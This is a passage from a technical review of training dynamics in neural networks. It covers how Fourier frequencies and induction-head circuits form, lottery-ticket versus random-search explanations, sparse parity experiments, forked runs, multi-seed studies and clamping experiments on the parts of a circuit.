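They also changed the starting strengths directly. A frequency survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that starting strength affects the outcome.

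But the strongest frequencies in ordinary random embeddings don't always survive. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues set all but two frequencies almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but the weaker sometimes died out while a frequency that had started near zero survived. They say this needs more investigation.

A frequency's early growth also helped predict whether it survived. Ding and colleagues measured how its strength changed over the first few training steps, and this change depends on the other layers as well as the embeddings. The equations of He and colleagues suggest why early growth helps predict survival, since a frequency grows faster when the input and output weights fit each other.

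A simple classifier that used both starting strength and early growth separated surviving from dying frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. This accuracy means little unless the sample contained similar numbers of each. With modulus 59, which Ding and colleagues used in some experiments, there are 29 frequencies. If three to five survive, predicting that every frequency dies would be right 83% to 90% of the time.

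Ding and colleagues could also describe the training curves well with equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the current strengths of the others. Some pairs competed, while others helped each other. In a trained network, keeping only one or two frequencies left the loss high, and keeping three brought it near zero. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network didn't generalize. So a frequency's starting strength, the other frequencies and weight decay all influence whether it survives.

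### An induction head described by a few numbers

Induction heads have no ready-made list of fragments like the frequencies in modular addition. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the symmetries of the task. Each sequence in the task consists of token pairs followed by a query. For example, the answer to "a b, c d, a" is b.

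Some tokens also have a fixed partner that the network can memorize. Take four tokens in which A is paired with B, and C with D. Relabelling the tokens makes no difference to the task as long as partners remain partners. If the weights treat tokens symmetrically to begin with, the average gradient does too, so a matrix that compares tokens always has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} s & t & u & u\\ t & s & u & u\\ u & u & s & t\\ u & u & t & s \end{pmatrix}$$

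Here $s$ is how strongly a token matches itself, $t$ is how strongly it matches its partner, and $u$ is how strongly it matches any other token. The token vectors average to zero, so adding the same number to every entry changes nothing. That leaves only two adjustable quantities, $s$ and $t$ relative to $u$, however large the vocabulary is.

Each pair also gets a random offset in its position code, so position is informative only within a pair. This leaves two more possible comparisons, with the same position and with the previous one. In a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, training can therefore move the first layer in 4 directions. It can move the second in 16, since that layer's queries and keys can each use either the original vectors or the first layer's output. The output layer adds 8, for a total of 28 directions in a network with about 49,000 trainable weights.

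Musat and colleagues prove that a network whose weights lie within these 28 directions stays there under gradient descent on the average loss. They don't prove that a network with ordinary random weights moves towards them, although their experiments suggest that it does.

In the run they examined, only four directions grew noticeably:

- **Look back:** the first-layer head attends to the previous token.
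- **Match:** the second-layer head finds the position where the first layer recorded the query token.
- **Copy:** the output layer predicts the token that the second-layer head attends to.
- **Memory:** the output layer predicts the query token's usual partner, without using the context.

They then trained the network again and removed everything outside these four directions after every step. The behaviour and the four strengths developed much as they had in ordinary training. On this basis they call the induction head a winning ticket.

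That name fits if it means a small part of the network that can learn the task alone. But every network of this design contains the same four directions, and random starting weights only determine how far it begins along each, so the experiment doesn't show that a lucky start was necessary. It weakens the argument that training would have to search an enormous space of weights, since four directions were enough. Musat and colleagues ran the comparison with one seed, and they identified the four directions by seeing which of the 28 directions grew.

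#### What the parts do alone

Musat and colleagues also removed parts of the finished network. The table shows in-context accuracy on sequences of rare tokens, whose vectors are redrawn so that the network can't memorize them.

| Directions kept | In-context accuracy | Accuracy from memory | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 77% | 22% | 1.41 |
| Look back, match and copy | 75% | 10% | 1.03 |
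| Look back and copy | 5% | 0% | 3.99 |
| Look back and match | 0% | 6% | 4.38 |
| Match and copy | 3% | 0% | 7.47 |
| Memory | 1% | 99% | 4.34 |

All three parts of the induction head are necessary for accurate answers, but copying lowers the loss even without the match. The vocabulary has 80 tokens, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of ln 80, or 4.38. Without the match, the second-layer head can only spread its attention evenly and copy the tokens it attends to, yet the loss is 0.39 lower than with even guessing.

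Match and copy without look back resembles Nanda and colleagues' rough circuit, in which the first-layer head spreads its attention evenly. Its loss is far worse than guessing, but that doesn't rule out the rough circuit as a starting point. Suppose the relevant pair is at positions 5 and 6 of a nine-token sequence, with the query at position 9. The query token makes up 1/6 of the first-layer blend at the answer's position, compared with an average of 0.095 over all positions, so a weak match directs slightly more attention than average to the answer. But the query token's share is even higher at its own position, 2/9, so a strong match mostly copies the query token and gives a confident wrong answer. Because a circuit that does harm at full strength can still help when it is weak, removing parts of a finished network is a poor test of how the circuit began.

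#### Competition with memorized answers

The memory direction can answer a query without the rest of the circuit, and it grew first. Once it works, the induction head gets little gradient from queries that memory already answers. If a fraction $f_r$ of tokens are rare, and common tokens have an unusual partner in a fraction $f_v$ of cases, Musat and colleagues prove that the induction head's gradient shrinks by a factor of approximately

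$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

For example, if 10% of tokens are rare and 20% of the common ones have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. In the simple growth equations, a constant factor of 0.28 would make the circuit take about 3.6 times as long to form. Repeating the relevant pair in the context speeds up formation. If the pair occurs twice among many others, the gradient roughly doubles.

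The formula holds for a large vocabulary and a fully developed memory. It describes a case where an early ability delays a later one, as single-token counting may do in Edelman and colleagues' experiments.

### Three possible induction heads

Musat and colleagues tested the effect of the starting weights most directly in a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. It could build an induction head from any two of them:

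| Circuit | Looks back in | Matches in | Copies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 2 |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 3 |
| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 3 |

Let $m_{12}$, $m_{13}$ and $m_{23}$ be the strengths of the match in each circuit. The researchers chose random starting values between 0 and 0.6 for $m_{12}$ and $m_{23}$, and set everything else to zero. They ran several thousand seeds with only rare tokens, so that memorized answers were useless. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time, and called the circuit with the lowest loss the winner.

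The circuit with the largest starting match didn't always win. Circuit 2–3 tended to win when $m_{23}$ was high, as expected if the largest start wins. But circuit 1–3 often won too, even though its own match started at zero. A higher $m_{12}$ seemed to help it, although $m_{12}$ isn't one of its parts. If the largest start always won, a high $m_{12}$ would favour circuit 1–2, but that circuit seemed to need a high $m_{23}$ as well.

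The boundaries between circuit 2–3 and each of the others were very sharp, so a small change in the starting weights could affect which circuit won. The boundary between circuits 1–2 and 1–3 was more gradual. Musat and colleagues' explanation is that these two circuits can cooperate, because both look back in layer 1 and they match in different layers. Circuit 2–3 needs the same layers for different jobs.

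Shared parts can explain why a circuit benefits from weights outside it. In the simple model where a circuit's output is the product of its parts, the match in circuit 1–3 grows as

$$\frac{dm_{13}}{dt} = a_1\,c_3\,E$$

where $a_1$ is the strength of looking back in layer 1, $c_3$ the strength of copying from layer 3, and $E$ the remaining error. Circuit 1–2 also strengthens $a_1$, because it needs the same first-layer head. So a high $m_{12}$ can help build a part that circuit 1–3 then uses.

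By the same reasoning, circuit 2–3 should help circuit 1–3 by strengthening $c_3$, but in the simulations its net effect appears to be harmful. The product model leaves out the conflict over how each layer directs its attention. Musat and colleagues suggest that a high $m_{23}$ strengthens circuit 2–3, which then hinders circuit 1–3 and gives circuit 1–2 an advantage. They find support for this in the training curves. A direct test would be to block circuit 2–3 during training and see whether circuit 1–2 loses that advantage.

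The starting values also matter for the stepwise explanation. No circuit had more than one nonzero part at the start, so none could have grown in the pure product model. They did form, so something else must have started them. The most likely cause is that copying was useful early. Once copying works, looking back can improve the match. Random batches could also have pushed the missing parts away from zero, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

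#### How much the simplified network leaves out

Musat and colleagues simplified the network as well as the task. Token and position vectors don't overlap, and each head has one trainable matrix for comparing queries with keys, where an ordinary transformer has two. Most importantly, each head has a fixed, working channel for whatever it attends to, so the network only has to learn where to attend and how to read the result. An ordinary transformer with random starting weights also has to learn what each head should write and how later layers should read it. This network therefore starts with an important part of the circuit already in place.

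In the three-layer experiment, the researchers also removed everything outside seven directions after each step. An ordinary network would start with random values in all seven, some of them negative, and could use many other directions. The sharp boundaries show that small differences in the starting weights can decide which circuit wins, but not how often this happens in ordinary training or how well anyone could predict the winner there.

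Even the list of useful parts may be incomplete. Musat and colleagues trained a five-layer network on a task that requires two lookups in a row, then searched for the directions it needed. In one network, keeping only the four expected directions gave 59% accuracy. Adding three more raised this to 92%, close to the full network's 94%. A prediction based only on the starting strengths of the four expected directions would have left out the other three.

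## Repeated training runs and the role of chance

If the induction head forms in different places in two networks, chance caused the difference. Whether this supports lottery-ticket selection or random search depends on when chance had its effect, at initialization or during training, and a single run can't show that.

### Three sources of chance

Ordinary training has three sources of chance: the random starting weights, the data order (which examples arrive in which batch) and gradient noise.

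Data order and gradient noise are easy to confuse. The order determines the direction of each update's error, and the batch size determines how large that error typically is. Raising the batch size from 32 to 128 halves the typical error. An experimenter can also create noise without any data order by computing the gradient from all the data and adding artificial noise.

| Source | How to change it alone | What a large effect would mean |
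|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | New weights, same batches in the same order | The start helps decide the outcome |
| Data order | Same weights and batch size, new order | Chance during training helps decide it |
| Gradient noise | Same weights, larger batches or added noise | The amount of noise matters, whichever way it points |

Nanda and colleagues used the full training set at every step of their main modular addition run, so the only randomness came from the initial weights and the choice of training pairs. A search driven by gradient noise could not have happened in that run. The smooth growth they measured therefore doesn't show how often such a search happens in ordinary training, where gradient noise is present.

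### The timing test

If random search has the same small chance $p$ of success at every step, the standard deviation of its waiting time across training runs should be almost as large as the mean. (The mean is $1/p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-p}/p$.) In a hypothetical case where the circuit forms after 10,000 steps on average, the standard deviation should also be about 10,000. A standard deviation of 1,500 would contradict this kind of search.

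Narrow timing across training runs rules out a single large lucky find, but it is compatible with a long series of small ones. If a search has $m$ equally difficult stages in sequence, and each is kept once found, the ratio of standard deviation to mean for the total search time falls to $1/\sqrt{m}$. A ratio of 0.15 requires about 44 stages of roughly 225 steps each.

Noise that creates a stage can also undo it, so something has to keep each stage in place. Gradient descent preserves a part only if the part already lowers the loss. A random search with 44 lasting stages would therefore also be stepwise formation, since chance would produce each stage and gradient descent would preserve it because it lowers the loss.

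Widely scattered times don't prove random search either. In the growth equations for a three-part circuit, which contain no noise, the wait is roughly one divided by the starting strength. If the leading circuit's starting strength is uniformly distributed between 0.01 and 0.03 across runs, the wait averages 55 units of time with a standard deviation of 18. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.32, about twice that of the 44-stage search.

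A better check is to look for very early successes, which a search with a constant chance of success per step must sometimes produce. Another is to repeat the run from the same starting weights with new batches. The times at which the behaviour is learned should stay scattered if noise drives the search, but most of the scatter should disappear if the starting weights determine those times.

### Sparse parity

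Barak, Edelman and colleagues ran both checks in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using a task that seems suited to blind search. In sparse parity, each input is a string of random bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them, but the network isn't told which. If three of 50 bits determine the label, there are 19,600 possible sets, and getting two of the three right predicts the label no better than getting none.

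Many kinds of networks, from single neurons to transformers, learned the task anyway. With up to 30 bits, up to four of them hidden, at least a fifth of the runs in each setting solved it within 100,000 steps at the best learning rate. The transformers needed Adam and batches of at least 16. In most settings the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly.

Across a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start of training. If the chance of success were the same at every step, about 67,000 of the runs (6.7%) should have finished within a tenth of the median time. A search with five equal stages would still have produced about 170 runs that finished within a tenth of the mean time. A search with 44 stages would have produced practically none, so this result alone doesn't rule out a search with that many stages.

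The second check is much harder for a staged search to pass. When Barak and colleagues repeated training from the same starting weights with different random batches, the learning times were similar, and they varied mainly between different starting weights. If luck with the batches produced the stages, the times would have varied widely even with the same starting weights.

They also argue from how training time grows with the number of bits. The probability that a random start is close to a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of bits, so blind search through the weights should take exponentially long. The measured times grew much more slowly on small problems. This is a good argument against blind search through the weights, but a weaker one against a search through sets of bits, because there are only 4,060 possible sets when three of 30 bits are hidden. The timing evidence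 is more useful against that kind of search.

#### How the first gradient finds the hidden bits

Their theory explains how training can make progress without an early reward for any single bit. In a five-bit example, two hidden bits together determine the label. One neuron adds up all five bits and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the loss is lower when the output agrees with the label. Neither hidden bit predicts the label alone, yet averaged over all 32 inputs, gradient descent raises the weight of each hidden bit by 0.1875 per unit of learning rate and lowers each of the other three weights by 0.0625. This happens because the neuron already combines all five bits, so the weight on one hidden bit affects how well the other is used.

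Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these two gradients a Fourier gap, which shrinks as the number of bits grows. With 51 bits and two hidden ones, the average push on a hidden bit's weight is 0.056, while a single example moves it up or down at random by about 0.7. Training with one example per step is therefore a random walk with a slight drift. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the random part grows in proportion to the square root of that number, so the drift becomes larger after about 160 steps if the gradient stays as it was at the start.

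The weights do wander early in training, as in the random-search explanation, but they don't have to reach the solution by luck, because the average gradient points toward it from the start.

For one specially designed network, Barak and colleagues could follow the whole course of training. It multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own share of the bits, and each share contains one hidden bit. Let $v_i$ be the weight on the hidden bit in share $i$. On average,

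$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \prod_{j\neq i} v_j$$

This is the same mutual reinforcement as in the earlier growth equations, but with the remaining error held constant. One theorem shows that, for three or more hidden bits and long inputs, training without noise spends nearly all of its time at an error rate above 49%, barely better than guessing. A second theorem covers training with random batches of any size, including a single example.

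That second proof applies only to the half of starts in which the product of the hidden bits' weights is positive. If the product is negative and the weights are equal in size, the equation makes all the $v_i$ shrink towards zero together, and training without noise never succeeds. A small random push could break the tie by carrying one weight past zero. Success from such a start therefore requires luck during training, but weights of unequal size would get past zero without it.

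In another experiment, Barak and colleagues trained a network whose parts are useless alone. It has three layers of weights and a squaring activation, and it can compute the product of four hidden bits by multiplying them in two pairs and then multiplying the results. If the first layer is trained by itself, its average gradient is zero. When all the layers were trained together, all ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps, even with only two neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The later layers gave the first layer a gradient even while they were untrained. An induction head could supply a gradient for the previous-token head in the same way.

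The sparse parity results undermine the argument that parts which are useless alone must come together by luck. They don't prove how an induction head forms, because sparse parity has no repeated text and no attention pattern to learn.

### Width as a supply of lottery tickets

A wider network contains more neurons that might start with favourable weights by chance. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), mostly the same team as in the earlier parity study, examined how far this luck can replace data and training time in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*. They trained networks on a fixed set of examples, which might not contain enough information for a network to find the hidden bits.

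Part of their theory is a lower bound on what training needs. Let $r$ be the number of weights, $T$ the number of steps, $m$ the number of examples, and $\delta$ the chance of success. For gradient training with a little worst-case noise, and leaving out logarithmic factors, success with more than that chance on every possible set of $k$ hidden bits out of $n$ requires roughly

$$r \times T \times m \;>\; \frac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

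Under this bound, a network with ten times as many weights could learn with a tenth of the steps or examples. The bound also permits this reduction if only one run in ten needs to succeed. It doesn't guarantee success, but Edelman and colleagues also prove that some networks can trade width for data in this way.

In one version, each neuron starts out connected to only a few randomly chosen bits. Suppose that two of 50 bits are hidden and each neuron starts with five connections. A given neuron then has a 10/1,225, or 0.8%, chance of being connected to both hidden bits. Such a neuron needs only about a tenth as many examples to single them out, because it is connected to fewer irrelevant bits.

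| Neurons | Chance that at least one starts with both hidden bits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks, with widths from 10 to 100,000, on between 100 and a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, from fewer examples and in fewer steps. Sparse starting connections also improved all three, and two connections per neuron worked best. They saw the same trade-off with ordinary dense starting weights, which their proofs don't cover.

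They describe width as parallel search, and the lucky neurons as winning lottery tickets. Both descriptions fit, but this search ends once the starting weights are drawn, and training then selects the lucky neurons. The random walk of Nanda and colleagues is different because it takes place during training. For their question, the result supports the lottery-ticket explanation. It also shows that a reliable outcome can depend on luck, since each neuron is unlikely to be a good one, but a network with 1,000 such neurons almost always has one.

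The earlier parity study by Barak and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that each neuron searches independently. They trained networks of up to three million neurons and found that, beyond a certain width, adding neurons hardly shortened training. If the searches were independent, a thousand times as many neurons should have cut training time by a factor of a thousand.

The difference in data explains much of this. In the earlier experiment, fresh examples kept arriving, so even a mediocre neuron could learn eventually, and a better one was only somewhat faster. If starting strengths follow a bell curve, the strongest of ten neurons averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the strongest of a million averages 4.9. In the three-part growth equations, 100,000 times as many neurons would therefore cut the wait only to about a third of its original length. With a small fixed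 set of examples, a mediocre neuron may never learn, so extra neurons can determine whether the network succeeds.

Parity also shows that learning depends less on luck when each part of a solution is useful as soon as it is found. Finding three hidden bits among 50 all at once means searching up to 19,600 sets. If the target also depended on the first hidden bit alone and on the first two together, a search could find the bits one at a time in at most 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 attempts. Edelman and colleagues cite work by Abbe and colleagues, who found evidence that the hardest single step determines how long a network takes to learn such a target. If copying is useful early in training, it could shorten the search for an induction head in the same way.

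### Forked runs

Researchers can find out when chance stops mattering by copying a network partway through training and continuing to train the copies with different data orders. If copies made at step 2,000, for example, always end up with the same solution, the data order after that step no longer affects which solution the network learns. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used this method on image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019).

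To test whether two trained copies of the network had reached the same solution, the researchers averaged their weights in different proportions, which traces a straight line between them, and measured the error along that line. They counted the network as stable if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

A hypothetical network outputs the product of its two weights, and the correct output is 1. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but the pair halfway between them is (0, 0), which outputs 0. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are also both perfect, and the pair halfway between them is (1.5, 0.75), which outputs 1.125 and is nearly right.

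Copies made at the very start ended up in different solutions for every network except a small one for handwritten digits. Halfway between the finished copies, the error was as high as with random guessing. Copies made later agreed:

- VGG-16, on small images, became stable after 1.5% of training.
- ResNet-20, on the same images, became stable after 3%, or 2,000 steps.
- Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, on the much larger ImageNet collection, became stable after 16% and 20%.

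Copies forked later in training also have less time to drift apart. To control for this, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of the two smaller networks for the full length after the fork, and the results hardly changed.

In these networks, chance during training affected the solution only early on. This resembles the two-circuit model, where a random change can alter which circuit wins only while both are small. It also makes Nanda's difficulty with the first 200 steps look more serious, since the data order in ResNet-20 mattered for ten times as long.

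*Where the winning tickets came from*

The same experiments changed the scope of the lottery ticket hypothesis. For ResNet-20 with its standard settings, Frankle and colleagues found that the original pruning procedure produced a subnetwork about three percentage points less accurate than the full network. The subnetwork could match the full network if they reset its weights to values from early in training instead of the starting values. Subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable to changes in the data order.

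So in larger networks, the tickets that pruning can find need some training before they work. They were not tickets from the start, but the early gradient may have created them, so calling them products of blind search would go too far. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the pruned ResNet-20 did match the full network from its original starting weights, although the full network was less accurate at that rate. The training settings therefore partly determine how much the outcome depends on the starting weights and how much on later chance.

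Forked runs would be just as useful for studying induction heads, but the test would have to compare which heads perform the two roles. Two transformers can use the same pair of heads and still be far apart by the straight-line test, because other parts of the network differ.

### Many seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training of five small language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Together with the original Pythia runs, this gives ten runs at each size. The models went through the same phases at about the same steps. Their answers to test questions stopped looking random around step 1,000, or about two billion tokens, close to the point at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

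Such regularity is unlikely if the phase could not start until one chance event occurred. If that event is equally likely at every step, the probability that the wait falls between any given time and twice that time is at most 25%. Ten independent waits would all fall within that range less than once in a million sets of runs. But the average of many random events is regular even if each event isn't. A score on test questions depends on many circuits, so the timing test needs measurements of a single circuit instead.

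Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two of the ten runs at the largest size, which had sudden spikes in the loss. The runs agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a question with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

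Each seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so the differences between runs can't be attributed to either one. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so every run saw different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order.

The published checkpoints could still help with the lottery-ticket question, because they include the starting weights of all 50 runs. Researchers could score every head at the start and check whether the scores predict which heads become induction heads. Few checkpoints cover the change, which happens at about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,200. After the start, the saved steps are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, so the nearest are 1,000 and 2,000.

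Other abilities appear in some runs and not in others. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small models on adding numbers longer than those in their training examples. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. An average can hide such a split. If half the runs score 95% and half score 5%, the average is 50%, even though no run scores close to 50%. When the researchers used the same seed at every size, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew for some seeds and improved smoothly for others.

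When repeated runs split into successes and failures, the split could reflect luck during training or luck in the starting weights. If a memoryless search takes 10,000 steps on average and training stops after 10,000, about 63% of the runs will have succeeded and 37% will have failed. The same split could arise without noise during training if 37% of the starting weights contain only fragments too weak to survive weight decay. Longer training would help distinguish these explanations. Another 10,000 steps would let 63% of the failed runs succeed if the search is memoryless, but none if their starting fragments are too weak. Repeating the failed runs from the same starting weights with new batches would be a further check.

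In Musat and colleagues' sweep over starting values for three possible induction heads, a small change in the starting values could change which head won. If an ordinary run begins near a point where the winner changes, a small difference in the batches could change the winner too. The data order would then matter a lot for some starting weights and very little for others, and an average over all starts would hide this interaction.

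### Training as random sampling

Some researchers think of training as randomly drawing a solution from all the weight settings that fit the data. On this view, training is more likely to find solutions that occupy more of the space of possible weights. Suppose that memorizing the training examples requires each of ten weights to fall within a particular tenth of its range, while a general rule lets those ten take any value. If nothing else differs, the general rule occupies ten billion times as much space.

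Langevin sampling is a precise statistical form of this idea. It follows the gradient and adds random noise at every step. In the long run it visits low-loss weights most often, with known probabilities. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would do the same if its gradient noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points in training. Real gradient noise needn't satisfy either condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant learning rate as first moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around it. The analysis treats the bouncing as sampling, but a circuit would have to form before then, while SGD is still moving towards the optimum, so this result doesn't explain how the circuit forms.

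*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often SGD arrives at each function that fits all the training examples, using several standard networks and datasets. It compared this with the function's probability under Bayesian sampling, which doesn't depend on the path of training. The two correlated closely, with smaller differences that depended on the optimizer. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the main reason networks favour simple functions that generalize well.

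This is good evidence about which functions training finds, but we can learn little from it about how a circuit forms. A function here is defined only by the network's outputs. If many different pairs of heads could form the same induction circuit and give the same outputs, they count as one function. The lottery-ticket explanation is about why one of those pairs formed the circuit rather than another.

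Agreement with random sampling also doesn't show that sampling happens during training. If training has no noise, the starting weights determine the solution. Runs from random starts will still find each solution with a probability equal to the share of starts that lead to it. If more starts lead to solutions that occupy more space, the results will look like random sampling although every run was deterministic.

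According to Nanda and colleagues, Beren Millidge proposed in 2022 that grokking may occur because SGD moves at random among weights that already fit the training data until it reaches a solution that generalizes. They reply that their network made continuous progress towards the general solution, and they cite the parity experiments in support.

The parity experiments are the stronger part of the reply because they used random batches, which made wandering possible and let Barak and colleagues compare the two accounts directly. They tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. Even while the loss was flat, this distance grew in a way that was clearly distinguishable from unbiased wandering. Measurable progress doesn't by itself exclude every kind of search, though. As they point out, a program that works through a fixed list of candidates also makes progress,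 since the number already tried predicts when it will finish. The close agreement between runs from the same starting weights is harder to reconcile with Millidge's account, because random walks with new batches should have reached the solution at very different times.

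## Experiments that block parts of a circuit during training

Repeated training runs can show whether a circuit depends on its starting weights or on the data order, but not whether one of its parts depends on another. To test that, an experimenter has to supply one part in finished form during training, or keep it from forming, and check whether the other parts appear sooner, later or never.

Removing a part from a finished network is easier than blocking it during training, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing an induction head from a trained model shows only that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint. A network can also need something early in training but not later. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study training as well as finished models, gives the example of neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. In a finished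 network they are a leftover from early training.

Experimenters also learn different things from supplying a part than from blocking it. In the earlier model of a three-part circuit, each part's growth rate is the product of the other two parts' strengths and the remaining error. Suppose every part starts at 0.01, except those the experimenter holds at their final strength of 1.

| Parts supplied | Time until the output reaches one half |
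|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| One | 4.6 |
| Two | 0.7 |

Supplying two parts removes the plateau, and the last part improves from the first step. All three parts are identical in this model, so none comes first in an ordinary run, yet supplying any one cuts the wait by 95%. A speed-up therefore shows that the parts reinforce each other, but not that the supplied part normally forms first.

Blocking one part of the circuit during training is more informative about the order in which the parts form. If every part needs the others, holding any one at zero prevents all of them from forming. If copying forms first because it is useful on its own early in training, it should still develop when attention to the right position is blocked, whereas blocking copying should prevent both from forming.

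### Supplying the parts of an induction head

The most detailed experiments of this kind are in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. Each training sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again. The transformer had to give the label that had followed that picture earlier. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the transformer had to look back instead of memorizing them. With 50 characters and five labels, there were 78,400 training sequences. The transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers.

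The researchers call their method clamping. Each time the network processes a sequence, they replace chosen activations, the intermediate values it computes, with values they set themselves. The rest of the network trains as usual.

They first tried a simpler method, taking the first layer from a finished network and training only the second. Training was much faster when both layers came from the same starting weights than when the first layer came from a network with a different seed. All the finished networks had working previous-token heads, but these heads wrote their records in different directions of the vector space. A first layer apparently learns to write in directions that its own second layer can already partly read. This supports the weak lottery-ticket claim, and comparing attention patterns alone would not have revealed it.

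Clamping activations avoids this mismatch. The researchers used it in a network whose only active second-layer head was the one that became strongest in ordinary training.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Recording, matching, copying | Similar to the run with nothing supplied |
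| The complete previous-token head | Matching, copying | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

These experiments identify three subcircuits: the previous-token head, the match between queries and keys in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. The sudden drop occurs only when at least two of them are being learned at the same time. This matches the multiplying model's prediction and is good evidence that the subcircuits reinforce each other as they develop.

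Supplying perfect attention to the previous token moved the drop surprisingly little, even though it gave the head the bias towards that token that Nanda and colleagues left to chance. But these sequences have only five positions, so a head that spreads its attention evenly already gives the previous token half of its attention at the first label and a quarter at the second. The same bias could matter far more in a passage of hundreds of tokens.

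The experiments also show that a progress measure may not reveal why part of a circuit forms when it does. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, the researchers gave the network perfect second-layer attention and measured the loss, which shows how well it could copy by then. Copying seemed to appear suddenly. But when they supplied perfect attention throughout training, copying improved smoothly from the beginning. Copying wasn't hard to learn, so in the ordinary run it was probably delayed until the rest of the circuit provided a useful gradient.

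There is also some evidence that the circuit formed in order, starting with copying. The early guessing between the two labels requires some copying, and by the checkpoint measure, copying also improved before the harder parts. However, some of this early copying may have happened in the first layer, outside the future induction head. In that case, copying could have been useful early without being the first step towards this circuit.

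*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly tested whether structure outside the circuit helps an induction head form. In its simplified transformer, 19 numbers describe everything relevant that the model learns, and three of them make up the induction head. Removing the other 16 either did not affect the head's emergence or sped it up slightly. The induction head therefore needed no other structure to form on that task, though one of its three parts could still have helped the others form.

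### How the data change the slowest part

The clamping experiments also show why the induction head forms later on some data. Using more characters or more labels delayed the drop in the loss, but for different reasons. When clamps supplied the other subcircuits, more characters slowed the learning of matching without affecting copying, and more labels made copying much harder to learn without affecting matching.

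So which part finishes last depends partly on the data. If copying finishes before matching in a run with many characters and few labels, the order might reverse with few characters and many labels. If it did, the order would reflect how difficult each part is, not a dependence of one on the other. The slow attention pattern in Gopalani and Hu's addition task may likewise be specific to their data.

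Extra labels had a less regular effect in unclamped networks. With some starting weights, a network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

### Induction heads that back each other up

With all eight second-layer heads available, several became induction heads. The strongest, Head 3, could reach 98% accuracy alone. Removing it from the trained network still left accuracy at around 98%, because the weaker heads together made up for it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. An experimenter who removed only one head at a time might wrongly conclude that most heads do nothing.

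The first layer also had backups. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each could give at least one of the strongest induction heads good enough input for the model to predict the correct label, out of two, more often than chance.

The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights, with only one second-layer head active throughout each run. Every head eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but at different times, and all took longer than the full network. Head 3 learned fastest alone and was the first to emerge in ordinary training. This looks like a race in which the starting weights give one head an advantage. Across five sets of starting weights, heads that learned faster alone also tended to become stronger in the full network, although the correlation was imperfect.

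The order in which heads emerged after the winner was harder to predict. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest alone, possibly because later heads learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Head 3 alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 sequences wrong, so a head that specialized in correcting those mistakes should do unusually well on those sequences. The other heads generally did worse on them than on the rest. But when the researchers gave each head perfect attention, two later heads were very accurate on the labels that Head 3 copied worst. The researchers considered the evidence inconclusive.

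Changing the data order made little or no difference, so the starting weights seem to have largely determined the outcome of this race, with chance during training playing little part. However, the experiment used a very small learning rate, 0.00001, which limits how far a noisy batch can move the weights. Data order may matter more at higher learning rates.

### A strategy that helps its rival

A head can also have an early use in a different circuit. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used a similar network but gave each of 12,800 characters a permanent label. Suppose that character X always has label 24, and a sequence contains X with 24, Y with 25, and then X again. The network can answer in two ways:

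- **Lookup:** find the earlier X and copy the label after it, as an induction circuit does.
- **Recall:** remember that X goes with 24, find 24 among the labels in the sequence and copy it.

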